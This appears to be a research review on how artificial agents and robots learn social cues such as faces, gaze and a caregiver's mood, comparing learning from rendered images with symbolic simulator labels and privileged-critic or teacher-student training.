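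Some social abilities develop much as usual in blind people. *Maternal care predicts facial expression processing in macaques* cites evidence that blind children produce facial expressions similar to those of sighted children, so people don't need to see a smile to smile. Studies reviewed in *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* found that blind adults use the same brain regions as sighted adults when they think about other people's thoughts.

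Blind infants are slower to develop joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know it. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, reports that they also start fewer interactions and sometimes freeze when someone speaks to them. They may be just as interested as other infants, since a baby who stops moving may be listening, but a still baby gives a parent less to respond to.

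Many blind children are also late to understand that other people can be mistaken. In the usual test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. According to *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment*, sighted children begin to answer correctly between ages three and five, and several studies have found a delay in children with severe visual impairment.

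In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave false-belief tasks to children aged seven to ten. The 23 totally blind children scored significantly lower than the 60 sighted children, and 33 children with some remaining sight scored in between. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability, which fits the idea that language can partly replace sight.

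Blindness may not cause all of the delay in blind children's theory of mind. Some conditions that cause blindness also affect the brain, and *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults* cites work in which only children with those conditions were delayed. Children whose blindness came from the eyes alone did as well as sighted children. A fair comparison would have to separate the two groups, because otherwise researchers may attribute a delay with a neurological cause to not seeing faces.

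These results suggest that people can learn to understand others without seeing faces, though probably more slowly. They only partly support Byrnes's remark that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. The false-belief tests measured whether children understood what somebody thinks, and a child could do poorly on them but still strongly want a parent's approval.

Blind children still hear laughter and irritation, and feel whether someone is holding them gently. Their parents also tend to be more explicit about their own feelings and intentions than parents of sighted children are. A parent who says "I'm so pleased with you" is giving the child something like a label, though the child has to learn what the words mean.

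### How much is instinct?

Researchers disagree about what turns newborns' preference for three blobs arranged like a face into an understanding of other minds. Almost none of them think that newborns already understand faces.

The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen has proposed that evolution supplied specialised machinery for this too, in the form of an innate "shared attention mechanism". *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* explains that the proposed mechanism uses information about where people are looking to help establish a theory-of-mind module in the infant. On this view, a child who can't see eyes loses the module's main source of input.

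In the 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that babies inherit a modest set of traits, including a friendly temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general learning. In Heyes's view, they learn most of what they need to understand other people from their culture. Children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, with help from adults who already can.

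*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes an account in which children build the concept of belief through conversation, at around four or five. Much younger children sometimes appear to understand false beliefs in experiments that don't require them to answer a question. Heyes has suggested that they may be responding to simpler perceptual cues in the scene, but the review says some recent infant results are hard to explain this way.

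Blind and deaf children both fit Heyes's account fairly well. Blind children can learn about minds by talking. Deaf children with hearing parents can see faces but often miss early conversation, and they tend to be late to understand false beliefs, whereas deaf children who grow up with fluent signers usually aren't. But a supporter of innate modules could reply that a module may accept more than one kind of input, and that blind and sighted adults use similar brain regions, as one would expect if the module existed.

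Heyes extends the argument to empathy, which on this account needs no special circuit. After many exchanges in which a baby smiles and its mother smiles back, the baby learns to connect the sight of a smile with its own pleasure, and seeing one can then make it a little happier. Byrnes's objection to empathy by default applies here too, since he would expect an ordinary predictor to unlearn the shared reaction.

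A simulation could compare the two accounts, but only if the agent has its own face or voice and the caregiver sometimes copies it. Most simulated caregivers in this area follow a script that ignores the agent's expressions, so the agent would lack the experience that Heyes considers essential. Blind babies could get that experience through sound, when a parent laughs along with them.

### What the label replaces

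The experiments with newborns and chicks support using a "face in view" label in place of an innate detector. A realistic version, though, would respond to any three suitable blobs and would matter most at the start of life. A yes-or-no label for eye contact is nearly as defensible if it works only when the caregiver faces the agent directly. The newborn experiments don't support labels that name the caregiver, give her exact gaze at any angle or report her mood.

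An agent that received all of those labels would miss several specific kinds of learning:

- Telling one person from another, including the fine differences in spacing that cataract patients struggle with.
- Recognising the same person or gaze when the head turns.
- Becoming better at familiar kinds of face and worse at unfamiliar ones.
- Finding out which faces, voices, touches and words go with which feelings.

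A symbolic label would also leave out the effect of attention on learning. A baby that turns towards faces gets more practice reading them and becomes better at it. The monkeys with masked carers got practice with hands instead. An agent with a "happy" label gets the same information wherever it looks, so its early preferences don't affect what it later understands about the caregiver's mood.

Adding a camera later might not make up for this. In the cataract patients, the deficits caused by a few months without ordinary sight remained after years with it. Artificial networks may not have a sensitive period of this kind, but a researcher could check by switching identical agents from labels to pixels at different points in training and seeing whether those switched late ever catch up.

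## What have artificial agents learned about social cues from images and sound?

Several groups have built agents and robots that start with camera images or sound instead of labels. Some learned to recognise their companions without any social reward, and others learned to read gaze from video without being given labels for where people were looking. These systems needed different substitutes for labels depending on the cue. A few that seem to learn from images and sound relied on ready-made detectors for the hardest part.

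### Raised together or alone

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University raises artificial animals inside a video game engine. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) put ten bird-like agents in a plain white room. Each had a 96-by-96-pixel camera and could move forwards or backwards, turn, or stand still.

The agents' only positive reward was curiosity. One network, the world model, turned the camera image into a short list of features and predicted what those features would be after the agent's next move. A second network chose the moves, and its reward was the size of the world model's error minus a small penalty for moving. Other agents are harder to predict than walls, so the researchers expected curiosity to draw the agents towards each other.

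After a million steps, the researchers stopped all learning and compared each agent's distance from its nearest neighbour with the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. On this measure, a score of 1 means no grouping and a score near 0 means a tight cluster. The trained agents scored 0.22. They also stayed together when the researchers moved the light by up to 90 degrees or changed its brightness, so they hadn't memorised one view of a companion.

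In the most useful comparison, researchers raised ten agents together and ten others alone in a simulated fenced field with grass, trees and mountains. They then tested each set as a group and measured how spread out the agents were. The agents raised together scored 0.40, while those raised alone scored 1.19, slightly more spread out than chance. Curiosity wasn't enough to make agents approach each other without early experience with companions.

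The statistics look stronger than they are because they compare 30 test episodes from one set of agents with 30 from another, rather than comparing many separate rearings. But Lee and colleagues repeated the rearing with larger and smaller networks and with sharper and blurrier cameras, and the agents grouped every time. The agents failed to group only when the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual strength.

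In the last experiment, each agent's only companion while it was being raised was a randomly moving object rather than another agent. The agents later spent more time near that object than near one with a different colour or shape, much as a chick becomes attached to a red box.

### Orange fish and blue fish

The group then turned to fish because biologists had already raised real zebrafish under controlled conditions. In one study, young zebrafish raised with companions of one pigment type later spent about 62% of their time near fish of that type, regardless of their own colouring.

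McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, copied the set-up. They raised four orange fish in one white virtual cup and four blue fish in another, again with curiosity as the only reward and a 64-by-64-pixel camera. They then stopped the learning and put each fish between an orange and a blue shoal. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the shoal of the familiar colour. Five fish spent over 90% of their time there and the other three only 55% to 63%, although all eight had the same learning algorithm and equivalent surroundings.

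*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024), the journal version, adds the controls. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and the same was generally true of fish raised together with a curiosity reward a thousand times weaker. Four kinds of curiosity all produced the preference, so it doesn't depend on one formula.

That paper also compares how grouping develops. The researchers raised 20 fish together for two million steps, saved their networks at 20 evenly spaced points, and matched these with 20 days of data from real zebrafish. Biologists had described the real fish with a simple rule. If a fish has N₁ others on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the N₁ side is

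P = p × N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) / 2

Here p is the share of the time that the fish pays attention to others, and the rest of the time it turns at random. In real zebrafish, p rises from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two fish on its left and one on its right should therefore turn left 59% of the time. In the artificial fish, p also rose during training and ended at or above the adult value.

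The match in timing is weak evidence because the researchers decided which training step counted as which day. The match in final behaviour is better evidence, though the match was imperfect. Real fish were as likely to turn towards a single fish as towards three, while artificial fish turned more readily towards three. The artificial fish also tended to swim in a line, while real fish swam both in a line and side by side. McGraw and colleagues think this is because real fish have an eye on each side of the head, while the artificial fish had one camera at the front.

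They conclude that social behaviour may not have needed special innate machinery to evolve, since general learning produced it here. They acknowledge having shown only that curiosity is sufficient, not that animals work this way. The chicks that prefer a stuffed hen after growing up in the dark suggest that at least some animals start with more than a general ability to learn.

These agents are also far from responding to an approving look, because nobody in their worlds has a readable face, a meaningful gaze or a mood. An orange fish could succeed by swimming towards orange patches, and it would follow a starving companion as readily as a well-fed one. The preference also depends on stopping the learning at the right time. If learning continued, the curious agents would keep seeking unpredictable things and would presumably lose interest in familiar companions.

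### How moving objects can reveal hands

Curiosity leads an agent to whatever is hard to predict, but some important social cues are small and easy to miss. Hands, for example, take many shapes and cover few pixels, yet babies soon pay attention to what hands are doing.

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) showed how a simple built-in signal could start this learning. The program processed about 65 minutes of black-and-white video of people walking, gesturing and moving objects. It searched for "mover events", in which something moves into a place, leaves, and changes what was there. It had no prior information about what hands look like.

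The program divides each frame into squares of 30 by 30 pixels. It registers a mover event when the following happens in one square:

1. Nothing changes for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the square and leaves it within a second.
3. The square is still again for at least two seconds.
4. It looks different from before.

A hand that picks up a cup produces this sequence, but a person walking past doesn't, because the background looks the same once they have gone. The program doesn't need to recognise the hand or the cup, or even to tell that they are separate objects.

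It then cuts out a larger patch around the square and treats it as a probable picture of a hand. Many of these guesses are wrong, but far fewer than with the other cues that Ullman and colleagues tried:

| How the program chose 2,500 patches | Patches that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Looks like an object of some kind | 0.2% |
| Stands out visually | 0.5% |
| Contains features typical of people | 1.8% |
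| Moves | 16.8% |
| Mover event | 64.7% |

A standard classifier trained on the mover patches was right 97% of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos. It recognised little besides grasping hands. To find more, the program tracked each detected hand for up to two seconds, which supplied pictures of the same hand in other positions. It also learned where hands are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It could then learn a new arm position from a hand it had found by shape, and use a familiar arm position to find a hand with a new shape. After three rounds, the program did almost as well as one trained on hands that people had marked.

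Views of one's own hands were a poor substitute as training data. The researchers filmed adults' hands from beside their heads and trained the same classifier on those pictures. On videos of other people's freely moving hands, only about 15% of its most confident detections were correct. One's own hand looks quite different to a camera from someone else's, which is a warning for simulations in which an agent learns about others from its own body, as Yoshida and Man's agents did with a shared code for expressions.

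### From a moved cup to a gaze

The program can also learn to detect gaze direction from mover events, because people usually look at an object just before and as they touch it. When the program detects a mover event, it finds the person's face and draws a line from the face to the event. It stores the picture of the face with the direction of this line, as a guess at where the person was looking. To estimate gaze direction in a new picture, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages their directions.

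The researchers trained the program on seven people at a time and tested it on an eighth, using 807 pictures in all. It was nearly as accurate as two adults who saw the same cropped faces. The program estimated only the direction within the flat image. The researchers left out pictures in which both adults were badly wrong or the program couldn't find the face.

The program didn't use the hand detector in this step. It learned the two skills separately from the same crude events. Ullman and colleagues gave it a ready-made face detector, on the grounds that babies can detect faces before they can follow a gaze.

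This is the clearest case so far of a crude signal replacing labels. The program works from pixels, and although its teaching signal is wrong about a third of the time for hands, the skill it learns goes well beyond that signal. A simulated agent could use the same method without reading any of the simulator's variables.

It works only if the simulated caregiver looks at what she is about to pick up. If her script controls her hands and eyes independently, the lines from her face to the objects she moves will be unrelated to her gaze, and the agent will learn nothing useful. Many designers would probably overlook this.

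It is also harder to think of an equally simple event that reveals a mood. Laughter might be one, since a laughter detector could supply an agent with pictures of laughing faces. But the detector would miss quiet pleasure, including most approving looks.

### Following a gaze, with and without pixels

Knowing which way someone is looking is different from following their gaze. Two models of how babies learn to follow gaze are useful to compare because one received the caregiver's head direction as a number and the other worked from a camera image.

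In *Gaze following*, Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) simulated a baby and a caregiver facing each other, with ten places around them, one of which holds something interesting. When the interesting thing moves, the caregiver looks at its new place 75% of the time. The baby earns a reward of 1 for looking at the caregiver or the interesting thing, and nothing for looking at an empty place. The simulation includes boredom, so the reward for looking at the same thing falls to 37% of its starting value after one step of about a quarter of a second. Without boredom, the baby's best strategy would be to look at the caregiver forever.

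Whenever the simulated baby looks at the caregiver, it receives her head direction as a numbered state. It has to learn which of 11 places to look at in each of 12 states (ten directions, facing the baby, and unknown), so a table of 132 values can hold what it learns about where to look. It first learned to look back and forth between the caregiver and other places, and later to look where she was looking. It learned more slowly when the room had several interesting things in it, because it sometimes found one where the caregiver wasn't looking.

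The model treats a baby's bad eyesight as equivalent to an unreliable caregiver. A baby that misreads the caregiver's head direction a quarter of the time benefits from it as much as a baby that reads it perfectly but whose caregiver looks the wrong way a quarter of the time. This is a reasonable approximation if the errors are random. Real errors are more systematic, since a baby can easily confuse a head turned 30 degrees with one turned 40 degrees, but hardly ever with one facing the other way.

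Each head direction in the model also corresponds to exactly one place, whereas a real line of gaze crosses many. *Learning gaze following in space* (Lau and Triesch, 2004) describes a related model that used depth perception to choose between the places along that line.

*How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?* (Nagai, Hosoda and Asada, 2003) describes a robot with a harder task than the simulated baby's. It had to learn from a 30-by-25-pixel image of the caregiver's face and the current angles of its camera. A small neural network turned these 752 numbers into a camera movement. The network had over 5,000 connections to adjust, compared with 132 values in the simulated baby's table.

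The robot received no feedback on whether it had looked at the right object. It had a built-in tendency to turn from the face towards brightly coloured objects, and whenever one ended up in the middle of its view, it counted the movement as a success and trained the network to make the same movement again. With ten objects around, it would at first pick the caregiver's object only one time in ten.

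The robot learned despite its mistakes because they followed no pattern. When the caregiver looked left, the correct object was always to the left, but the wrong ones could be anywhere, so their effects largely cancelled out. As training went on, the robot relied more on the network and less on bright colours, so it chose the caregiver's object more often, which improved its training examples. Its success rate rose from chance to a high level even with ten objects. It also learned to find objects outside its original view by turning partway, then using the picture of the caregiver's face together with its new camera angle.

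The researchers collected 125 real face pictures with the correct camera movements, then added distracting objects in simulation. The robot located the face by comparing the image with a stored template.

| System | What it receives about the other person | What teaches it | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triesch and colleagues | Head direction, as a numbered state | Reward for seeing interesting things | Where to look for each state |
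| Nagai and colleagues | A small picture of the face, already located | Any bright object in the middle of its view | Which face pictures go with which movements |
| Ullman and colleagues | Video, with a ready-made face detector | Objects that change place | What hands look like, and which faces go with which gaze directions |

None of the three systems received the correct gaze target as a teaching signal. Triesch's simulated baby got the most help with perception, but it still had to discover that head direction predicts something worth seeing. Giving the baby head direction as a number therefore does little harm if a researcher wants to study that discovery.

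Image input matters more for predicting mistakes. A later robot from Nagai's group learned to follow gaze from side to side before up and down, because pictures of the face varied more horizontally. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested whether babies do the same. Babies saw a photograph of a woman whose eyes pointed left, right, up or down, with identical objects in all four places.

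Of the time the 12-month-olds spent looking at the objects, 34% went to the correct one when the gaze was horizontal and 18% when it was vertical. Looking at random would give 25%. They had no trouble looking up or down when an object simply appeared there. Six-month-olds followed neither kind of gaze, and 18-month-olds still followed only horizontal gaze.

A table of numbered head directions treats "up" and "left" alike, so it would never have led to this experiment. Silverstein and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out babies also understanding something about other people's intentions. But it is a good example of what a rendered or real image can add, because the robot's difficulties came from the picture and some of them resembled a baby's.

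Movement is another cue that a fixed number leaves out. Nagai's *Motion Information Accelerates Learning of Joint Attention* describes a robot that used both a still image of the face and the motion of the head as it turned. The still image gives the exact direction but is hard to interpret, while the motion gives only a rough direction but is easy to learn from. If a simulated caregiver's head jumped from one angle to another, the agent would lose the easier cue.

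### Are relations enough?

A system that can tell who is looking at whom can use this to judge how people are interacting. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, tested how much such relations help. Their network, SocialGNN, represented people and objects as points and connected them, for instance when one person was looking at another. SocialGNN predicted people's judgements of social interactions better than a comparable network that received visual features without the connections.

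This suggests that a caregiver's gaze is more useful to an agent as a link ("she is looking at the cup") than as three numbers in a long list. However, SocialGNN was given the gaze links and didn't have to detect them, so its results support using symbolic encoding to study social judgement but not to study perception.

### Tone of voice and a turning head

Approval was one of the first social signals a robot recognised from sound. In *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, Breazeal and Aryananda (2002) trained the robot Kismet to tell approval from prohibition by the pitch and loudness of a person's voice, without understanding the words. People tend to exaggerate these differences when they talk to babies, and to some extent when they talk to robots.

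Unlike the hand and gaze systems, Kismet learned from recordings that people had labelled. It learned to recognise tones of voice from the labels, but this doesn't explain how a baby would learn that one tone means something good and another something bad.

An agent could treat a recognised tone of voice as a reward, but people don't give feedback consistently. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) report that people training robots praise more than they criticise, and give less feedback overall as training goes on. An agent that treated every silence as disapproval would therefore receive less reward as its behaviour improved. They also note that natural signals such as expressions take no extra effort from the person but change slowly, which can slow learning.

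In *Neural Network Based Reinforcement Learning for Audio-Visual Gaze Control in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lathuilière, Massé and colleagues (2017) combined sight and sound to teach Nao, a small humanoid robot, where to look. At each step the robot could turn its head left, right, up or down, or keep it still. It earned one point for each face in view and, in one version, another point if somebody in view was speaking.

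The robot had a real camera and four microphones, but its learning network received neither images nor sound. Existing software found 18 body parts, such as noses, elbows and knees, and marked them on a seven-by-five grid. Other software marked the directions that speech came from. The network only had to learn how to turn the robot's head in response to these marks.

It learned some sensible things about people. If it saw only legs, it could look up to find the face, and it did better with all the body parts than with faces alone. Sound helped too. These are the average rewards per step in simulation:

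| What the network received | Faces only rewarded | Speaker also rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Vision | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Both, combined late in the network | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The simulation contained only moving body parts and marks for speech, with no pictures or recordings. The researchers made it miss some faces and report speech in the wrong places, as the real detectors would. The network trained in this simulation worked on the real robot without further training, and failed mainly when people moved quickly. Another network, trained on real indoor videos, didn't transfer well because the people in them hardly moved and their faces were nearly always at the same height.

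The same approach would suit a simulated caregiver. The agent would learn to cope with imperfect recognition, though it would learn nothing about recognising people. Decoys would remain a problem, since this robot would presumably have counted a poster of a smiling family as several faces.

### Could a pretrained model be the agent's eyes and ears?

Ullman's program used an existing face detector, and the Nao robot used existing software for bodies and speech. General AI models could now handle much more of the perception, because they can describe a whole scene, for example by reporting that a woman looks pleased and is facing the door.

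The reliability of such a description depends on the cue. Tests by Chen and colleagues gave discouraging results for tone of voice, though newer models may do much better. A designer shouldn't assume that a model that reasons well about people can also recognize cues in how they speak.

A simulator makes it easy to check whether a model recognizes social cues correctly. The designer can render the caregiver thousands of times, changing her expression, gaze, position and lighting one at a time, and compare the model's outputs with the simulator's variables. The test should include polite smiles, a "well done" spoken in a flat voice, and a portrait on the wall. It should also use the faces and voices that the agent will encounter, because a model that is accurate on photographs may make mistakes on crudely animated faces.

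If the model passes, it could work well for detecting whether a person is present. Basing a reward on its estimate of the caregiver's mood is more problematic. Although the model has to infer the mood from the picture, it was trained on many human descriptions of emotions, so the reward would have the same weakness as one based on the simulator's "happy" label.

It would be better to give the agent the kind of internal model activity in which Peng and Nuchged often found the emotion, without the model's final output. The agent would then have a rich description of the sight or sound, but would still have to learn which part of it goes with someone being pleased.

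The cleanest version would use a network that has never been trained on emotion labels. McGraw and colleagues cite work in which networks learned to recognise objects from babies' head-camera videos without labels. A network like that could give an agent a few months' worth of visual experience before it meets its caregiver, and the agent would still have to learn what her smile means.

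## What does learning from pixels cost, and can labels be used in training only?

An agent that learns from rendered scenes usually needs far more computing than one that receives symbolic features, so a researcher with a fixed budget can test fewer ideas. To reduce the computing needed, the researcher can use symbolic features throughout, or render the scenes and use the simulator's labels during training only.

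### Why researchers choose symbols

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) offers both encodings of the same world. Its environment, Multi-Agent Craftax, is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight zombies. An agent can receive either the picture a human player would see or a list of numbers. Most of the numbers come from 21 small maps of its surroundings, each marking one kind of object or creature. An optional setting adds the health, food, drink and energy of any other player in view, which would suit an experiment like Yoshida and Man's.

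Ye and colleagues ran most of their experiments on numeric inputs because these need a smaller network and less training, which makes experiments faster. The environment can run 100 million training steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU).

A new agent trained alongside an expert completed 14.4 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with 15.4 for an agent that couldn't see the expert. The numeric input rules out poor perception as the reason for the lower score, since it gave the agent exact information about the expert whenever the expert was in view. Ye and colleagues suspect that the agents were too rarely near each other to learn much.

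### How much harder are pixels?

In 2020, the gap between numbers and pixels was very large. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, compared agents on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged body walk. Some received the exact positions and speeds of the body's parts, and others received camera images. These are the average scores over the six tasks, out of 1,000:

| What the agent learned from | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
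|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 774 | 902 |
| Pixels, with the same algorithm | 216 | 216 |
| Pixels, with CURL | 560 | 846 |

CURL adds a second training task that requires no labels. It crops the same few frames in two random ways and trains the agent's image encoder to produce similar outputs for both crops and different outputs for frames from other moments. CURL closed most of the gap without giving the agent any new information, so the pixels must have contained most of what the agent needed, and the plain algorithm had failed to extract it.

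A year later, Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*, taught a simulated humanoid to walk from pixels. Their method, DrQ-v2, randomly shifts each training image by up to four pixels so that the agent can't rely on exact positions. Most tasks took about eight hours on one GPU. *Squint* (2026) points out that DrQ-v2 needs little experience but takes longer to train as a result.

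Agents that learn from pixels can now do as well as agents that receive the state, at least on some tasks. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) reports equal performance on every task it tested, using a single consumer GPU. *Echo* (Khandate, 2026), a preliminary study, reached target scores in 60% less time than that method on three movement tasks and 56% less on two robot-hand tasks.

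Large networks still take a lot of computation to train this way. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to teach a simulated car to drive from pixels. Copying a teacher that received the positions of roads and cars as numbers took about 3,000 times fewer steps than learning from reward. The comparison leaves out the teacher's 25 billion training steps, but these took little computation because the teacher was a small network that processed no images.

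None of these tasks involves reading a face. A walking body fills much of the picture, whereas the caregiver's mouth is tiny and disappears when she turns round. The gap could therefore be wider for social signals than in these tasks.

### How fast can a simulator draw a caregiver?

Drawing simple scenes is no longer the main problem. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2026), in *PyBatchRender*, drew 1.6 million pictures a second on one GPU, at the same 64 by 64 pixels as the caregiver scene. Their scene was only a pole balanced on a cart. More detailed worlds are much slower:

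| Simulator | Scene | Speed on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyBatchRender | Pole on a cart | 1.6 million frames a second |
| Madrona | Pole on a cart | 403,000 frames a second |
| Isaac Lab and ManiSkill3 | Simple scenes | Up to 50,000 frames a second |
| Gigapixel | Traffic, with boxes for cars and people | 50,000 agent steps a second |
| Household simulator in the BEHAVIOR challenge | Household tasks | 33 steps a second |

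A common learning algorithm can process only about 30,000 to 50,000 frames a second, so rendering faster than that hardly shortens training. Rendering 100 million frames takes 33 minutes at 50,000 frames a second, but 35 days at 33 frames a second.

Rowe and colleagues built Gigapixel, which is about 1,000 times faster than the photorealistic driving simulator they compared it with. The household figure comes from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which ran six copies of the simulator at once. Rendering smaller images there saved only 15% of the time, so much of the time must go to something else, presumably the physics.

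These speeds also come from running many worlds in parallel, which doesn't help an agent that has to live through one long childhood. Each copy of the household simulator ran at about 5.5 steps a second, but a second of simulated time takes 30 steps. At that rate, the 20 years of experience that Byrnes hopes to fit into a week would take 109 years.

A realistic caregiver would take more work to simulate than the rigid boxes and poles in the fast simulators, because her face has to change shape. PyBatchRender doesn't yet support animated skeletal meshes, the usual way to make a character's body move. An expressive face also needs separately moving eyes, many small muscle movements and enough pixels to show them. A voice takes fewer numbers to represent than a picture, but the researcher also needs a way to generate speech that matches her mood and lip movements. Published speeds for large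 batches of talking faces are hard to find, so a researcher should time a small trial before planning a large study.

Drawing the faces in advance saves time. Seven expressions at three strengths, from 36 angles and in ten kinds of light, make 7,560 pictures, which take up about 93 megabytes at 64 by 64 pixels. However, the agent might memorise them, and static images don't show how a smile begins and fades.

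### A critic that knows her mood

Labels can speed up training without ever reaching the policy. In Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, the policy (the "actor") sees images while the critic, which estimates future reward, receives the simulator's true state. Applied to the caregiver, the algorithm works like this:

1. The simulator sets up the room and draws the view from the agent's camera.
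2. The policy chooses an action from the picture, with some randomness so that it tries new things.
3. The simulator carries out the action, calculates the reward and draws the next picture. It stores the step twice, once as pictures and once as true states, including "happy" = 1.
4. The critic learns from the stored states.
5. The policy learns from the stored pictures, by shifting towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
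6. After training, the designer throws the critic away.

In step 4, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) is the total reward it expects after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Training moves the estimate towards

y = r + 0.98 × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy would choose from the next picture. Suppose the caregiver smiles, so r is 1, and the critic's estimate of what follows is 5. The target is then 5.9. If the critic had predicted 5.0, the step went better than expected, so training raises the critic's estimate for that action.

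Pinto and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real robot that had to pick up, push or move a block. The policy with the privileged critic succeeded in all five attempts at each task. When the critic also had to work from images, the policy failed every time. Policies with the privileged critic also failed every attempt when the researchers didn't vary the textures, lighting and camera position in training, or left out a technique that relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the block ended up.

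The original critic receives only the current state, and *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) explains that such a critic gives biased estimates when a good policy depends on what the agent has seen before. In a social task, suppose one agent has just looked at the caregiver's face and another hasn't, and both now stand behind her. The first agent is better prepared, but the critic gives both the same estimate because the room is in the same state, so it may undervalue looking at her face.

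The solution is to give the critic what the agent has observed as well. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) also shows that the critic doesn't need the full state. Without biasing the policy's training, the critic can use any signal that depends on the state, and well-chosen signals sometimes worked better than the full state. A designer could therefore give the critic the caregiver's location but not her emotion.

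### A teacher that never has to look

Labels can also train a teacher for the agent to copy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, used this method for simulated driving. Their teacher learned from about four hours of an autopilot's driving and received a map that marked lanes, traffic lights, cars and pedestrians. A student with only a forward-facing camera then learned to choose the same path as the teacher. These are its success rates in a town it hadn't trained in:

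| How the student learned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Copying the autopilot, without a teacher | 20% |
| Copying the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| Copying the teacher while the student drove | 64% |
| Recorded drives, with the teacher's answer to every possible command | 96% |
| Both improvements | 100% |

A teacher helped only when the researchers used it for things a recording can't do. It could correct the student's own mistakes, and at every junction it could supply the right path for turning left, turning right and going straight.

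This works well when the camera shows what the teacher's decision depends on. Suppose instead that the caregiver has her back to the agent and is equally likely to be cheerful or upset. The agent should invite her to play if she is cheerful and bring her a blanket if she is upset. The right choice gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. The agent can also walk round to see her face first, for a penalty of 0.1.

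A teacher that receives her mood as a label chooses correctly straight away and always earns 1. The student sees the same view of her back every time, but the teacher invites her to play half the time and fetches a blanket the other half. Either action earns the student 0 on average. An agent that learned from its own rewards could learn to look first and earn 0.9.

More demonstrations wouldn't help the student, because the teacher has no reason to look at her face and so never demonstrates looking. Letting the student act during training solves only part of the problem. If the student happens to move to where it can see her face, the teacher shows it how to respond, but nothing teaches it to go there. Nor does anything teach it to ask her what is wrong or check whether she has cheered up. An agent that cared about her would presumably do all of these things, so a researcher testing a social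 instinct would want to see them.

Khandate calls this problem the imitation gap. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge it in driving, where the teacher can react to something hidden from the student's camera.

Imitation itself may be part of the problem. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) compared a student that copied a teacher with a policy that learned from reward using a privileged critic. Both used the same frozen vision network and 150 GPU-hours. In familiar simulated conditions, the reward-trained policy succeeded only 8.6% more often. When the researchers varied factors such as object weight, camera view or starting position, the student lost about 42% of its success rate and the reward-trained policy lost 14%. On a real robot, the student inserted a peg in 23.3% of attempts and the reward-trained policy in 66.7%.

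Marangola and colleagues describe one earlier method for reducing the imitation gap, which trains the teacher and student together and lowers the teacher's reward when they disagree. In the caregiver example, a large enough penalty would make it worthwhile for the teacher to walk round and look, since the student could then see why the teacher chose the blanket.

Khandate's Echo reverses the roles by having an agent that receives the state copy the agent with the camera. The copy takes little compute to run and gathers extra experience without rendering images. A privileged critic learns from both agents' experience and trains the camera agent. Because the state-based agent copies the camera agent, it doesn't demonstrate solutions that the camera agent couldn't have found.

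*FOCUS* (2026) starts training with the simulator's state and gradually switches to camera images, while the value estimator keeps its privileged information. This approach seems riskier for social behaviour because, while the agent still receives the mood as a number, it might get used to acting without looking.

### Predicting the label on the side

A designer can also train the policy network to predict the simulator's state from images, without giving it the state as an input. Pinto and colleagues trained one layer of the network to do this, which made training faster on two simple tasks and steadier on a harder one.

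Relying on predictions for all of an agent's decisions can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues trained one network to draw the teacher's map from the camera image, froze it, and trained a second network to drive from the predicted map. Success rates ranged from 30% to 65%, depending on the town, the weather and the training data, compared with 100% for the student. The predicted maps looked good on recorded drives, but slightly unfamiliar views produced map errors that caused the driving network to make mistakes. A frozen smile classifier could cause similar mistakes in an instinct circuit when the agent sees the caregiver from a new angle.

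### Which method suits a social instinct?

Teacher-student training is the least suitable method, even without the imitation gap, because the student doesn't learn from a reward. If the student brings the caregiver a blanket, it has copied the teacher well, but this doesn't show that the instinct circuit would have led it to help. The method could still be useful for teaching an agent to walk or carry things before the social experiment begins.

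Predicting the caregiver's mood is a poor training task for testing Byrnes's hypothesis, because it trains the agent's perception on the answer that the circuit is supposed to find without help. Predicting the positions of the furniture or the agent's own hands doesn't have this problem.

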